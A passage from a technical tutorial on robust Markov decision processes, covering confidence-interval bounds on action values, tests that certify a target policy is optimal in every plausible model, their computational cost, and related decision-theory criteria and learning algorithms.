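The recursion's bounds may no longer be exact when the unknown values for different state-action pairs are linked. Suppose the analyst knows that the rewards of x in G and L add up to exactly 1.2, perhaps because a fixed budget pays for both. The two rewards can no longer be 0.85 and 0.25 at once. The worst plausible case for A is now 0.85 in G and 0.35 in L, which makes A worth 1.175 instead of 1.15. The recursion still gives 1.15, which is a valid lower bound but 0.025 too low. The worst case for B is 0.95 in G and 0.25 in L, because B usually leads to L, so no single model attains both minimums. Grand-Clément gives a similar example in which one unknown probability governs the transitions out of two states, and its worst value for one state is the best for the other.

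Links between the actions of one state do not affect the bounds in a two-period problem with a fixed target policy, since each action value uses only one of those actions. They do matter for policies that randomise. Suppose one action leads to a good state with unknown probability p and another leads there with probability 1 − p. If the actions are treated separately, either might never reach the good state. But a policy that chooses each action half the time reaches it with probability one half, whatever p is. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that sa-rectangular sets can produce overly conservative policies for this sort of reason, and compares two weaker conditions that still permit efficient computation.

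In small problems, an analyst can compute the exact bounds for a linked set, as in the budget example. In general, however, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this using a classic problem about routes through a network. Each point in the network is a state with one action, and only the starting state gives a reward. The plausible transitions follow the network's connections, and for each state, the probabilities of entering it must sum to one. The worst model keeps the process away from the starting state for as long as possible. The longest possible absence is a tour that visits every other state once before returning, so computing the worst-case value reveals whether such a tour exists, which is an NP-hard question. By contrast, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that for sa-rectangular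 sets defined by linear constraints, a computer can check in polynomial time whether a fixed policy's worst-case value reaches a given threshold.

An analyst with a linked set therefore usually drops the links, as Schnitzer and colleagues do for the Mars rover, and accepts wider intervals. Dropping links can only make lower values too low and upper values too high, so it may make a good action fail the test but cannot make a bad one pass.

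The bounds may also be too wide, though still valid, if the process can be in the same state in several periods and the true probabilities never change. A plausible model must then use one distribution for that state in all of those periods, but the recursion may use a different worst distribution in each, because the order of the next-state values can change as the end approaches. This cannot happen in the two-period example, where no state occurs twice.

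### Following the target policy or the best action

The recursions above assume the learner follows the target policy after its first action. Many published versions instead assume it continues with the best available action. *Exploiting generalization in the subspaces for faster model-based learning* (Hashemzadeh, Hosseini and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2017) does this with a Hoeffding radius for rewards and an L1 region for transitions. Only the state values change, becoming V⁻(s) = maxₐ Q⁻(s, a) and V⁺(s) = maxₐ Q⁺(s, a). The results then bound the value of acting optimally rather than of following a particular policy.

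If the lower value of the target action exceeds the upper values of its alternatives in every later state, the two versions give the same values, because the target action attains both maximums. This holds in the example, where x is worth at least 0.85 in G and y at most 0.45. The versions differ when the data don't determine which action is best in some later state. If nobody had tried y in L, its reward could be anything from 0 to 1. The upper value of L would then be 1 for a learner that continues with the best action, but still 0.35 for one that continues with x. The upper value of B, which usually leads to L, would rise from 1.01 to 1.44 for the learner that continues with the best action.

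Continuing with the target policy therefore keeps uncertainty about later decisions from affecting the evaluation of the first one. The intervals for A and B stay as narrow as before. The only wide interval is the one for y in L, where x must still pass a separate test.

### Adding a bonus instead of searching over models

Even-Dar and colleagues compute both values without searching for the worst distribution. They sum the estimated reward and the estimated average of the next-state values, then add a bonus to get the upper value or subtract it to get the lower one. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits and grows with the largest total reward the learner could still collect.

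Hoeffding's inequality justifies this because each visit to a pair produces one number, the reward plus the true optimal value of the next state. In the first period of the example, this number lies between 0 and 2, so its radius is twice that of a reward, or 0.10. Adding the 0.05 from the second period puts A between 1.13 and 1.43. This interval is slightly wider than the one from the plausible set because the bonus allows for any next-state values between 0 and 1, while the search over models uses the fact that G and L differ by only 0.6.

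The table shows the intervals for each version, first with a radius of 0.05 everywhere and then with no data on y in L.

| Method | A | B | A, y untried in L | B, y untried in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible set, then target policy | 1.15 to 1.41 | 0.75 to 1.01 | 1.15 to 1.41 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Plausible set, then best action | 1.15 to 1.41 | 0.75 to 1.01 | 1.15 to 1.51 | 0.75 to 1.44 |
| Bonus, then best action | 1.13 to 1.43 | 0.73 to 1.03 | 1.13 to 1.56 | 0.73 to 1.49 |

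The bonus can be much tighter when there are many next states. In the earlier example of ten equally likely next states and 1,154 visits, suppose that five states are worth 1 and five are worth 0. The expected next value could then be as much as 0.296 below its estimate with separate Hoeffding intervals, or 0.072 below with the L1 region. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the next value gives a bonus of 0.05, regardless of the number of next states.

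Using the bonus saves computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The bonus bounds the values in the true environment with high probability, but not in every plausible model. This is enough to identify the action that is best in the true environment, but not to predict the actions of a learner that might plan with any plausible model.

Using Hoeffding's inequality also restricts which policy can follow the first action. Even-Dar and colleagues can apply the inequality to the optimal value because, as they note in their proof, that value is not a random variable. The value of a target policy fixed in advance is not random either. But if the analyst chose the target policy after looking at the data, its value depends on the same records that produced the averages, and the inequality no longer applies directly. A plausible set avoids this problem because, once it contains the true model, its bounds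 hold for every policy at once.

Even-Dar and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't need an estimated model. It updates an upper and a lower estimate after each observed transition, in the style of Q-learning, and uses about as much memory as Q-learning does.

### Clipping at known limits

If every reward must lie between 0 and 1, a plausible reward interval should not extend beyond those limits. Truncating it there is safe because this excludes only impossible models. Intervals for probabilities can also be truncated to [0, 1], and bounds on the total reward over k remaining periods to [0, k].

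At a radius of 0.05, clipping changes nothing in the example because the highest upper reward is 0.95. With 129 visits per pair, the radius would be 0.15, and the interval for x in G would extend to 1.05. Clipping it at 1 would lower the upper value of A from 1.67 to 1.62. The effect is greatest for actions with little data. An untried action has no finite Hoeffding radius, so without known limits its upper value would be infinite, and no other action could pass the test.

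Even-Dar and colleagues state the limits on rewards and values but do not clip their bounds to them. In their model-free version, the upper estimate starts at the largest possible value multiplied by a logarithmic factor, which is more than six for three states, two actions and a 5 per cent error allowance. Clipping would remove this excess immediately. The limits have to come from knowledge of the system, such as the scale used to record rewards. The highest reward in the data is not a valid limit, because a higher one may still occur.

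### Discounted problems with no fixed end

Without a last period, the induction has no obvious starting point. In a discounted problem, the analyst can start from any guess for the state values and apply the recursion repeatedly, with the discount factor γ multiplying the sum over next states:

Q⁻(s, a) = r⁻(s, a) + γ · min Σ P(s′) · V⁻(s′)

Each update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their expected next values differ by at most d under any distribution, so the minimums over those distributions also differ by at most d. After discounting, the difference is at most γd. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same values from any starting point. The upper recursion behaves the same way.

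Dean and colleagues call this procedure interval value iteration. The final order of the state values determines the worst model, but that order is not known in advance. Each round therefore sorts the states by their current values, picks the worst distributions for that order, and updates the values once. Dean and colleagues report that for a fixed policy the results converge to the lowest and highest values over all models in the family. Because the final values have one fixed order, one unchanging model attains all the lower values, so the slack from repeated visits disappears.

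With rewards between 0 and 1, the analyst can start the lower values at 0 and the upper values at 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can exceed. Updating a valid bound gives another valid bound, by the same two inequalities as before. The analyst can therefore stop early and still have a valid interval, although it will be wider than necessary.

For a machine with one state, one action, an estimated reward of 0.5, a radius of 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the lower value starts at 0, rises to 0.45 and then 0.855, and approaches 4.5. The upper value starts at 10, falls to 9.55 and then 9.145, and approaches 5.5. In any problem with this discount factor and reward scale, both values are within 0.001 of their limits after 88 updates, since 10 × 0.9^88 is just below 0.001.

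### Undiscounted problems with no fixed end

Without discounting, the total reward may still be finite, for example if the process eventually reaches a state where it stays and earns no further reward. But the updates may no longer be a contraction, which makes it harder to know when to stop iterating.

Many programs stop when an update changes the values by less than a small threshold. Without discounting, the size of the last change does not in general give a bound on the remaining error. Suppose a state gives a reward of 0.001 per period and the process leaves it for good with probability 0.001 each period. The expected total is 1, but the first update from 0 gives 0.001, so a program with a threshold of 0.01 would stop there and report a value a thousand times too small. In a discounted problem, the same rule is safe if the analyst correctly converts the threshold into an error bound.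 With γ = 0.9, a last change of 0.001 means that the values are within 0.009 of their limit.

Meggendorfer and colleagues solve this by computing a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. The lower action value is a single number, the minimum over all plausible models, and its two bounds show how precisely the computer has found it. The upper action value needs its own pair of bounds. These bounds serve a different purpose from the interval between the lower and upper action values.

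The upper bound is the harder one to compute. Suppose the learner can either stay in a loop of states that gives no reward or leave and collect 1, so the true value is 1. If the upper bound starts at 5, it never falls, because staying in the loop leads back to states whose bound is also 5. Meggendorfer and colleagues merge the states of each such loop into one and delete the actions that stay inside it. Leaving is then the only option, and the bound falls to 1. They prove that both bounds then converge, so the program can stop once the gap between them is below the required precision.

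Meggendorfer and colleagues' general method assumes constant support, meaning that all plausible distributions for a state-action pair allow exactly the same next states. Without this assumption, a worst or best case may not exist. In their example, a state leads to a goal with probability p and to a dead end with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. The chance of eventually reaching the goal is 1/(1 + p) for positive p. This approaches 1 as p shrinks but drops to 0 at p = 0. An interval for p that starts at zero includes this jump. The assumption is not needed when the sets of distributions are defined by linear constraints and the learner maximises total reward.

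*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also keeps lower and upper values for each state, which bound the probability of satisfying a requirement. The method first identifies the states where success is certain or impossible and fixes their values at 1 and 0. It then updates both values for the remaining states and multiplies the upper value by a factor below one to make it converge. This factor can push an upper bound below the true value. For example, if a state leads to success with probability 0.25, to failure with probability 0.25 and back to itself otherwise, the true probability is 0.5. Multiplying by 0.99 at every update would bring the upper bound down to about 0.49.

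### What existing programs handle

A small problem like the two-period example needs only a spreadsheet. For larger ones, the published descriptions from 2024 give the following picture.

| Program | Plausible transitions | Objectives | Stopping rule without a fixed horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Intervals, constant support | Reaching a goal, total reward | Small change |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Intervals | Reaching a goal, discounted reward | Small change |
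| Prototype by Meggendorfer and colleagues | Intervals, linear constraints, L1 and other distance regions | Total reward, shortest path, long-run average | Guaranteed precision |

Mathiesen and colleagues tested IntervalMDP.jl on 35 models with a horizon of 200 periods, so deciding when to stop iterating was not an issue. On the largest model, PRISM took 1,235 seconds, while IntervalMDP.jl took 372 seconds on a CPU and 30 seconds on a GPU.

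Guaranteed precision does not seem to add much running time. Meggendorfer and colleagues compared their prototype with PRISM on four undiscounted models with about 20,000 to 217,000 states. The prototype was faster on two of them and took about twice as long on the other two, even though it computed both the lower and upper bounds to within a millionth.

IntervalMDP.jl accepts intervals for transition probabilities but only one exact reward per state. A user with uncertain rewards can still obtain both bounds from two runs, one with the lowest plausible rewards and the worst transitions, and one with the highest plausible rewards and the best transitions. One reward per state is enough because fixing the target policy leaves one action per state. The runs return state values, and one more step of each recursion gives the lower and upper values of every alternative action.

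## Testing whether the target action is robustly better

Once every action has a lower and an upper value, the test takes one subtraction per state. For a target policy π, the margin in state s is

margin(s) = Q⁻(s, π(s)) − max Q⁺(s, a)

where the maximum runs over all actions a other than π(s). The target policy passes the separate-bounds test if the margin is positive in every state and period. In the two-period example with a radius of 0.05, it passes.

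| State | Lower value of the target action | Highest upper value among the alternatives | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | x: 0.85 | y: 0.45 | 0.40 |
| L | x: 0.25 | y: 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Start | A: 1.15 | B: 1.01 | 0.14 |

### Why positive margins are enough

If the margin is positive in every state, the target policy is the only optimal policy in every plausible model. We can prove this for any plausible model by working backwards from the last period.

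In the last period, only the immediate reward counts, so a positive margin makes the target action strictly best. A policy that chose any other action in that state, even occasionally, would earn less there.

For an earlier period, suppose that the target policy is the only optimal one in all later periods. The best achievable value of each next state, V*(s′), then equals the value of following the target policy from there, V^π(s′). It follows that, for every action a,

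Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V^π(s′) = Q^π(s, a)

The two recursions enclose the right-hand side in every plausible model. For every alternative a, therefore,

Q*(s, π(s)) ≥ Q⁻(s, π(s)) > Q⁺(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a)

The target action is strictly best in this period too, and the same argument applies one period earlier. By "the only optimal policy" I mean the only policy that is optimal from every state, because a policy that differs from the target only in a state the process never reaches would earn just as much from the start.

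The equation in the middle of the proof requires positive margins in all later periods. Without them, the target policy might not be the best continuation.

The result also holds for a discounted problem with no fixed end, even though there is no last period to start from. If the target action has the highest value in every state when the target policy is followed afterwards, then V^π solves the equation V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)]. The right-hand side is a contraction, so the equation has only one solution, which is the optimal state value. Because the inequalities are strict, no other policy is optimal.

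The margin is also a lower bound on the value lost by choosing another action. In every plausible model, a policy that starts with B is worth at least 0.14 less than the target policy, whatever it does afterwards. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) defines the gap of an action as the optimal value of the state minus the optimal value of that action. The gap depends on the true model, which the learner does not know, whereas the margin is computed from the data alone. When the policy passes the test, the margin is no larger than the gap of any alternative in any plausible model. In the estimated model, for example, B has a gap of 0.40.

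Only one target policy needs testing, the one that is best under the estimated model. The estimated model is itself plausible, so no other policy can pass.

### A policy can fail and still be best in every plausible model

With about 450 visits to each pair instead of 1,154, the radius would be 0.08. The lower value of A would then be 1.07 and the upper value of B 1.09, so the margin at the start would be −0.02 and the policy would fail, even though A is better than B in every plausible model. The lower value of A is computed with a reward for x of 0.82 in G and 0.22 in L, while the upper value of B is computed with 0.98 in G and 0.38 in L, and no single model contains both sets of rewards.

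The discrepancy can be much larger. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) studies whether a new policy is at least as good as the one already in use. In its example, both policies pass through the same highly uncertain state, and the new one makes a better choice before reaching it. The new policy returns 11 and the old one 10 if that state turns out well, and −9 and −10 if it turns out badly. The new policy is better by 1 either way, but a comparison of separate bounds rejects it because its lower bound, −9, is below the old policy's upper bound, 10. The old policy would fail the same test against itself, since its bounds are −10 and 10.

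The shared-model test removes this problem by valuing both actions in the same model. For each state s and each alternative a, the analyst computes

min over plausible models of [ Q^π(s, π(s)) − Q^π(s, a) ]

and the target policy passes if every one of these minimums is positive. At the start of the example, the difference between the two actions is

Q(A) − Q(B) = (r_A − r_B) + (p_A − p_B) · (V_G − V_L)

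where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of reaching G. With a radius of 0.05, the smallest difference in immediate rewards is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, the smallest difference in probabilities is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.4, and the smallest difference between the values of G and L is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.5. The minimum is therefore 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, compared with a margin of 0.14. With a radius of 0.08 it is −0.06 + 0.34 × 0.44 = 0.09, so A passes. In G and L the two tests give the same numbers, because the rewards of x and y have separate intervals and nothing follows them.

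A target policy passes the shared-model test if and only if it is the only optimal policy in every plausible model. The backward argument above proves one direction, with the positive difference replacing the two bounds. For the other direction, suppose the target policy is the only optimal policy in every plausible model. Then every difference is positive in every such model. Because the confidence intervals include their end points, some plausible model attains the smallest difference, which must therefore be positive.

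A policy that passes the separate-bounds test always passes the shared-model test, because within any one model, the target's value minus the alternative's value is at least the target's lower value minus the alternative's upper value.

### What the exact test costs

For a state with few next states, the calculation is short. If the transition probabilities are fixed, the difference between two actions is a linear function of the next-state values, so it is smallest when each value is at one end of its interval. The analyst can try every combination of end points, use sorting to find the worst transitions for the target and the best for the alternative in each, and keep the smallest difference. The example has four combinations, and an action pair with ten next states between them has 1,024.

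With more than two periods, this procedure gives only a lower bound on the true minimum, because it lets the next-state values vary independently even when they depend on the same later rewards and transitions. The bound is still valid and never worse than the margin, so it is worth trying when the separate-bounds test fails narrowly.

No efficient method is known for computing the exact minimum in general. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the smallest difference between the returns of two fixed policies is NP-hard, even if each state-action pair has its own region of plausible transitions. The same model must give one policy a low return and the other a high return, and these requirements conflict in states that both policies visit.

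The problem remains hard when the policies differ only in their first action, as they do in the shared-model test. Suppose A leads to one group of intermediate states and B to another. Each intermediate state leads to one of several final states with completely unknown probabilities, and each final state has an unknown reward between 0 and 1. In the worst model for A, every intermediate state after A would lead to a final state with reward 0, and every intermediate state after B would lead to one with reward 1. Since the two groups share final states, the analyst must check whether any assignment of rewards makes all of this possible at once. This is an NP-hard version of the satisfiability problem in logic, and it arises with only three periods.

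Petrik and colleagues show that the problem is simpler when the transitions under the old policy are known exactly. The old policy's return is then the same in every plausible model, so only an ordinary worst-case calculation for the new policy is needed. Their practical algorithm treats those transitions as exact even when they are estimates, which they justify by noting that the data often come from running the old policy. In their simulations, it found better policies than the separate-bounds approach when data were scarce. However, the algorithm cannot provide a certificate, because treating estimates as exact may exclude the true model from the set considered.

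An analyst who needs the exact answer can use a general-purpose solver. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) writes the value of each policy as a sum of products of unknown probabilities and minimises the difference between two policies' values. The solver replaces each product with a new variable, which gives a linear problem whose solution bounds the minimum. It then splits the ranges of the unknowns until the bound is tight enough. The paper cites earlier work in which such methods handled hundreds of variables.

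The solver can also stop before finding the exact minimum, because only the sign matters. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) applies this to single-period problems by computing a falling upper bound and a rising lower bound on the minimum together. The solver can stop once the upper bound is negative, which means some plausible model favours the alternative, or once the lower bound is positive, which means none does.

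### The same two tests in decision theory

Decision theorists developed both comparisons for imprecise probabilities, where a set of probability distributions replaces a single one. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the main criteria. Under interval dominance, one decision beats another if its lowest expected gain exceeds the other's highest, as in the separate-bounds test. Under maximality, one decision beats another if its expected gain is higher under every distribution in the set, as in the shared-model test. Both criteria keep every decision that no other decision beats. A third criterion, E-admissibility, keeps the decisions that are best under at least one distribution.

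Troffaes illustrates them with a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. There are six decisions, each with its own payoffs.

| Decision | Payoff for heads | Payoff for tails | Range of expected gain | Criteria that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | All three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
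| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Interval dominance removes only decision 4, which is worth at most 2.30, while decision 5 is always worth 2.35. Decision 6 remains because its range overlaps all the others. But decision 1 is better than decision 6 by at least 0.02 at every allowed probability, so maximality also removes decision 6.

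Decision 5 is maximal because no single rival always beats it. It is better than decision 3 if heads has a probability below 0.35, better than decision 2 above about 0.41, and better than decision 1 below about 0.59. Yet it is never the best of the six, because decision 2 or decision 3 beats it at every probability. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains the difference by the order in which the rival and the distribution are chosen. Maximality allows a different distribution for each rival, whereas E-admissibility requires one distribution under which the decision does at least as well as every rival. Troffaes gives another reason to drop decision 5. Choosing decision 2 with probability 0.2 and decision 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected gain of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands.

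Maximality and E-admissibility can differ only when both keep several decisions, so they always agree on whether a single decision is robustly optimal. If only one decision is E-admissible, it is strictly better than every other decision under every distribution, so it is also the only maximal decision. Interval dominance may keep several decisions even when the other two criteria keep only one.

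The number of calculations depends on whether the analyst already has a candidate. Checking one target against k − 1 alternatives takes k bounds if each action is bounded separately, or k − 1 minimum differences if the actions are compared under shared models. Finding all surviving decisions takes more calculations. Nakharutai and colleagues count 2k − 1 linear optimisation problems for interval dominance and up to k(k − 1) for maximality, which is 99 and up to 2,450 for 50 decisions. They halve the larger number by sorting the decisions by expected gain under one plausible distribution, since a decision with a lower gain there cannot beat a higher-gain decision under every plausible distribution.

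Troffaes suggests removing decisions by interval dominance first and applying the more computationally demanding criterion to the rest. In the benchmarks by Nakharutai and colleagues, this helped only one of the three approaches they compared, and their own algorithm was fastest without it. Their benchmarks used single-period problems, and each exact comparison was a linear problem. Screening first is more likely to save time in longer decision problems, where an exact comparison can be far harder than computing two bounds.

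### Why the test goes state by state

Troffaes also warns that dynamic programming, the general method behind backward induction, does not work with interval dominance. According to *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011), this is because one option may interval-dominate another if a certain event occurs, but stop doing so once both options include the same uncertain payoff if the event does not occur. The shared payoff widens both ranges until they overlap. Maximality avoids this problem because it compares both options within the same model, where the shared payoff cancels.

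The example has the same problem if the analyst compares whole policies. A policy that follows the target except for choosing y in L is worse in every plausible model, since x beats y in L by at least 0.10 and A leads to L at least 15 per cent of the time. But its upper value from the start is 0.55 + 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 1.38, well above the target policy's lower value of 1.15. Most of the uncertainty comes from A and G, which both policies share.

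The warning therefore applies to comparisons between complete policies. The separate-bounds test compares single actions, each followed by the target policy, and its proof requires only that the target action be best in each later state under every plausible model. The state-by-state version takes less computation and is more likely to pass.

### What to report when the test fails

If the separate-bounds test fails, the analyst should first check whether some plausible model favours an alternative. For example, if nobody ever tried y in L, a plausible model gives a margin of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 in L. The analyst should report such a model because it shows which data are missing.

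The analyst can also list the actions that remain in each state. Here only x remains in G, while x and y both remain in L. At the start, only A remains if the learner continues with x. If the learner continues with the best action, B also remains, because B's upper value is then 1.44. A state that passes with the bounds for the best continuation does so whether or not the other states pass. Both versions are worth reporting if the analyst says which continuation each one assumes.

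The analyst can bound how much the target policy might lose compared with the best policy, even without identifying the best policy. With y untried in L, no policy is worth more than 1.51 from the start, and the target policy is worth at least 1.15, so it loses at most 0.36. Valuing both policies in the same model reduces this bound to 0.26. The worst case is a model in which y gives a reward of 1 in L and the best policy starts with B. If a loss of 0.26 is acceptable, the target policy may be good enough to use before anyone has tried y in L.

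### Eliminating actions during learning

A learner still collecting data can use the bounds to decide what to try next. It can follow the elimination rule of Even-Dar and colleagues, which drops an action once its upper value falls below the highest lower value in that state. Their bounds assume the best continuation, so the learner can drop actions in one state before it has identified the best action in the others. Because the learner checks the bounds after every step, their bonus includes a term that grows slowly with time to limit the error probability across all checks.

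In discounted problems, the learner stops when the upper and lower values of every remaining action, in every state, are less than

ε(1 − γ)/2

apart, where ε is the loss the user is willing to accept. It then chooses the action with the highest lower value in each state. If the learner stops, this policy is within ε of optimal from every state with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds are valid, so the learner never drops an optimal action and the lower value of each remaining action is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of its true value. A known result says that choosing actions by values with an error of at most e loses at most 2e/(1 − γ), which here equals ε.

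The condition is demanding when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.9 and an acceptable loss of 0.1, the intervals must be narrower than 0.005. But the learner can stop even if two actions are equally good, even though no amount of data would give either a positive margin over the other. If the bounds are valid and only one action remains in every state, the resulting policy is exactly optimal.

Even-Dar and colleagues tested elimination in 2006 on a queue that holds up to five data packets, worth 1, 20 or 150 each. The learner had to accept or reject each packet on arrival, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. They compared their model-free version with Q-learning that picked a random action 10 per cent of the time, the best rate they found. Over 15 runs of 400,000 steps, the learner with elimination chose nearly optimal actions more often, reached higher values and varied less between runs.

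The experiments also included random problems with 20 states and 50 actions per state. When each action could lead to only three states, elimination needed about half as many samples as ordinary Q-learning to reach the same precision. When actions could lead to any state, it needed about 40 per cent fewer. In these comparisons, both learners chose at random among their available actions, so the savings came from no longer sampling eliminated actions.

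The queueing experiment did not follow the theory exactly. Even-Dar and colleagues started the upper and lower values close together, allowed elimination only after an initial period of exploration, and changed the constants in the bonus. They explain that they were interested in short-term results. The experiment is therefore evidence that elimination can speed up learning, but it does not test the guarantee. The theory starts the two values far apart, which would probably make the first eliminations come much later.

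### Certificates that bound the loss

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) addresses a related problem. The performance of a learner that is still exploring may vary widely between episodes, and its users cannot tell in advance how well it will do. Before each episode, the paper's algorithms output an interval for the policy's expected total reward and an upper limit on how far that reward falls short of the best possible. A doctor could overrule the learner for a patient if the certified performance was too low.

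Their algorithm for finite problems computes an upper bound on the optimal value of each action and a lower bound on its value under the current policy. The policy chooses the action with the highest upper bound. At the start of the episode, no policy can have a value above that action's upper bound, and this policy's value is at least the action's lower bound, so its loss relative to an optimal policy is at most the difference between the two.

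With the intervals from the plausible set at a radius of 0.05, such a learner would choose A and certify an expected total between 1.15 and 1.41, with a loss of at most 0.26. The separate-bounds test shows from the same intervals that the loss is zero, because the upper value of B is 1.01, which is below 1.15, so the target policy is optimal in every plausible model. The learner's loss bound stays above zero because it reflects the uncertainty about A and does not use the bounds of the rejected actions.

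If B were exactly as good as A, the certificate would be more useful than the test, because neither action could pass the test but the certified loss would still shrink as data accumulated. Such certificates suit users who need to know whether performance is acceptable. They do not identify the best action, so users cannot rely on them to predict which action another learner would choose from the same data.

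Dann and colleagues prove that large certificates become rare. With S states, A actions and H periods, the number of episodes in which the certified loss exceeds ε is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, at most

(SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε) · ln(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For small ε the first term dominates, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

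A simulation tested whether certificates reveal a sudden drop in performance. The problem had 10 states, 40 actions and five periods, and the rewards depended on background information that changed from episode to episode, as it would with different customers. After two million episodes, the distribution of this information changed. The true and certified losses both jumped, and their correlation over the whole run was 0.94. The certificates are upper limits and can be well above the true loss, but their rise was a clear warning that the learner was facing cases it had not yet learned to handle.

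## Which learners the certificate speaks for

A positive margin proves that the target action is best in every plausible model, but predicting what a learner will choose takes one more step. Most learners give each action a number, its internal value, and choose the action with the highest one. If every internal value lies between that action's lower and upper value, a positive margin forces the learner to choose the target:

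internal value of target ≥ Q⁻(target) > Q⁺(alternative) ≥ internal value of alternative

The learner only has to avoid valuing the target below its lower bound or any alternative above its upper bound. It does not have to compute these bounds or even have a model.

The certificate applies to a learner that plans backwards if the learner's rewards and transition probabilities lie within the analyst's confidence radii and every margin is positive. The learner then chooses the target action in the last period, so its plan for each earlier period continues with the target policy. The earlier proof that the bounds enclose every action value therefore also covers the learner's internal values.

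In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) use the same idea for two competing learners. They construct a box, with one interval for each combination of actions, that contains all the value functions the learners might derive from the data. The box may also contain value functions that no single model could produce.

The separate-bounds test also covers such combinations, an advantage over the shared-model test. In the two-period example with a radius of 0.08, A passes only the shared-model test, so any learner that plans in a single plausible model will choose A. But a learner that valued A at its lower bound of 1.07 and B at its upper bound of 1.09 would choose B.

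### Learners that stay within the bounds

The table shows the internal values of several learners at the start of the example, with a radius of 0.05. The bounds are 1.15 to 1.41 for A and 0.75 to 1.01 for B.

| Learner | A | B | Condition for staying within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the point estimate | 1.28 | 0.88 | Untried actions have intervals that contain the learner's default values |
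| Optimistic, using a plausible set | 1.41 | 1.01 | Its radii are no larger than the analyst's |
| Pessimistic, using a penalty | 1.13 | 0.73 | Its penalty fits within the analyst's intervals (here it does not) |
| Worst-case planner | 1.15 | 0.75 | Its plausible set is no larger than the analyst's |
| Posterior sampling | Varies | Varies | The model it draws is plausible |
| Splits its data | Varies | Varies | Its partial estimates stay within the radii |

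A learner that uses the point estimate plans in the estimated model, at the centre of the plausible set. Tabular Q-learning converges to the same values as this planning if it replays a fixed dataset for long enough, but its values can be far from these if it stops early.

Optimistic learners choose the action with the highest upper value, because an action that might be very good is worth trying. Hashemzadeh and colleagues point out that their recursion for upper values is the same as the planning step of MBIE and UCRL2, two well-known exploration algorithms. If such a learner uses the analyst's radii, its internal values are the upper action values.

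Pessimistic learners are common in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed dataset. The one-period rule in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) subtracts from each action's average reward a penalty that shrinks as the number of visits grows, then chooses the action with the highest result. This protects the learner from actions that look good only because of a few lucky outcomes. Value iteration with lower confidence bounds applies a similar penalty in every period.

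The pessimist in the table uses the bonus from Even-Dar and colleagues as its penalty, so it values A at 1.13, slightly below the analyst's lower bound of 1.15. The analyst can account for this by recomputing the bounds with the learner's wider intervals. The lower value of A is then 1.13 and the upper value of B is 1.03, so the margin falls from 0.14 to 0.10 but remains positive.

Worst-case planners apply the recursion for lower values directly. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the minimum in this recursion from simulated next states, which adds an error. If each internal value can be wrong by up to e, the margin has to exceed 2e, so a margin of 0.14 is enough when the errors are below 0.07.

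Some pessimistic learners score whole policies instead of actions. The algorithm in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds each policy's lowest value over all models in its confidence set and returns the policy whose lowest value is highest. If that set is the analyst's plausible set, passing the shared-model test is enough to predict which policy the algorithm returns. In the model where the target policy does worst, any policy that differs from it in a state the process can reach has a lower value, so that policy's lowest value over the set is also below the target's.

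Posterior sampling combines the data with prior beliefs to get a probability distribution over models, draws one model from it, and acts optimally in that model. The drawn model usually lies in the plausible set when data are plentiful. With 1,154 visits and a uniform prior, the drawn probability that A leads to G is more than 0.05 from its estimate in fewer than one draw in 10,000. A strong prior that conflicts with the data could put many more draws outside the set.

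Other learners split their data and use separate parts for separate calculations, which keeps the errors independent. If a learner uses a random half of the visits to each pair, its average differs from the analyst's. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference to 0.05 at the same error allowance, so the analyst's radius is still large enough. If the learner uses one of K equal parts, the required radius grows by a factor of √(K − 1), to 0.10 for a fifth of the data.

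The radius must be larger if the learner also adds a bonus. With half the data, the learner's Hoeffding radius is 0.07, and adding this to the 0.05 gives 0.12. Action x then fails in L because its lower value, 0.18, is below the upper value of y, 0.22. *Quantile of Means* (2026) describes a learner that is optimistic without a bonus. It splits the visits to each pair among several datasets, computes a value from each, and uses a favourable quantile of the results. The analyst would again need radii that suit the smaller datasets.

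### Why the test needs both bounds

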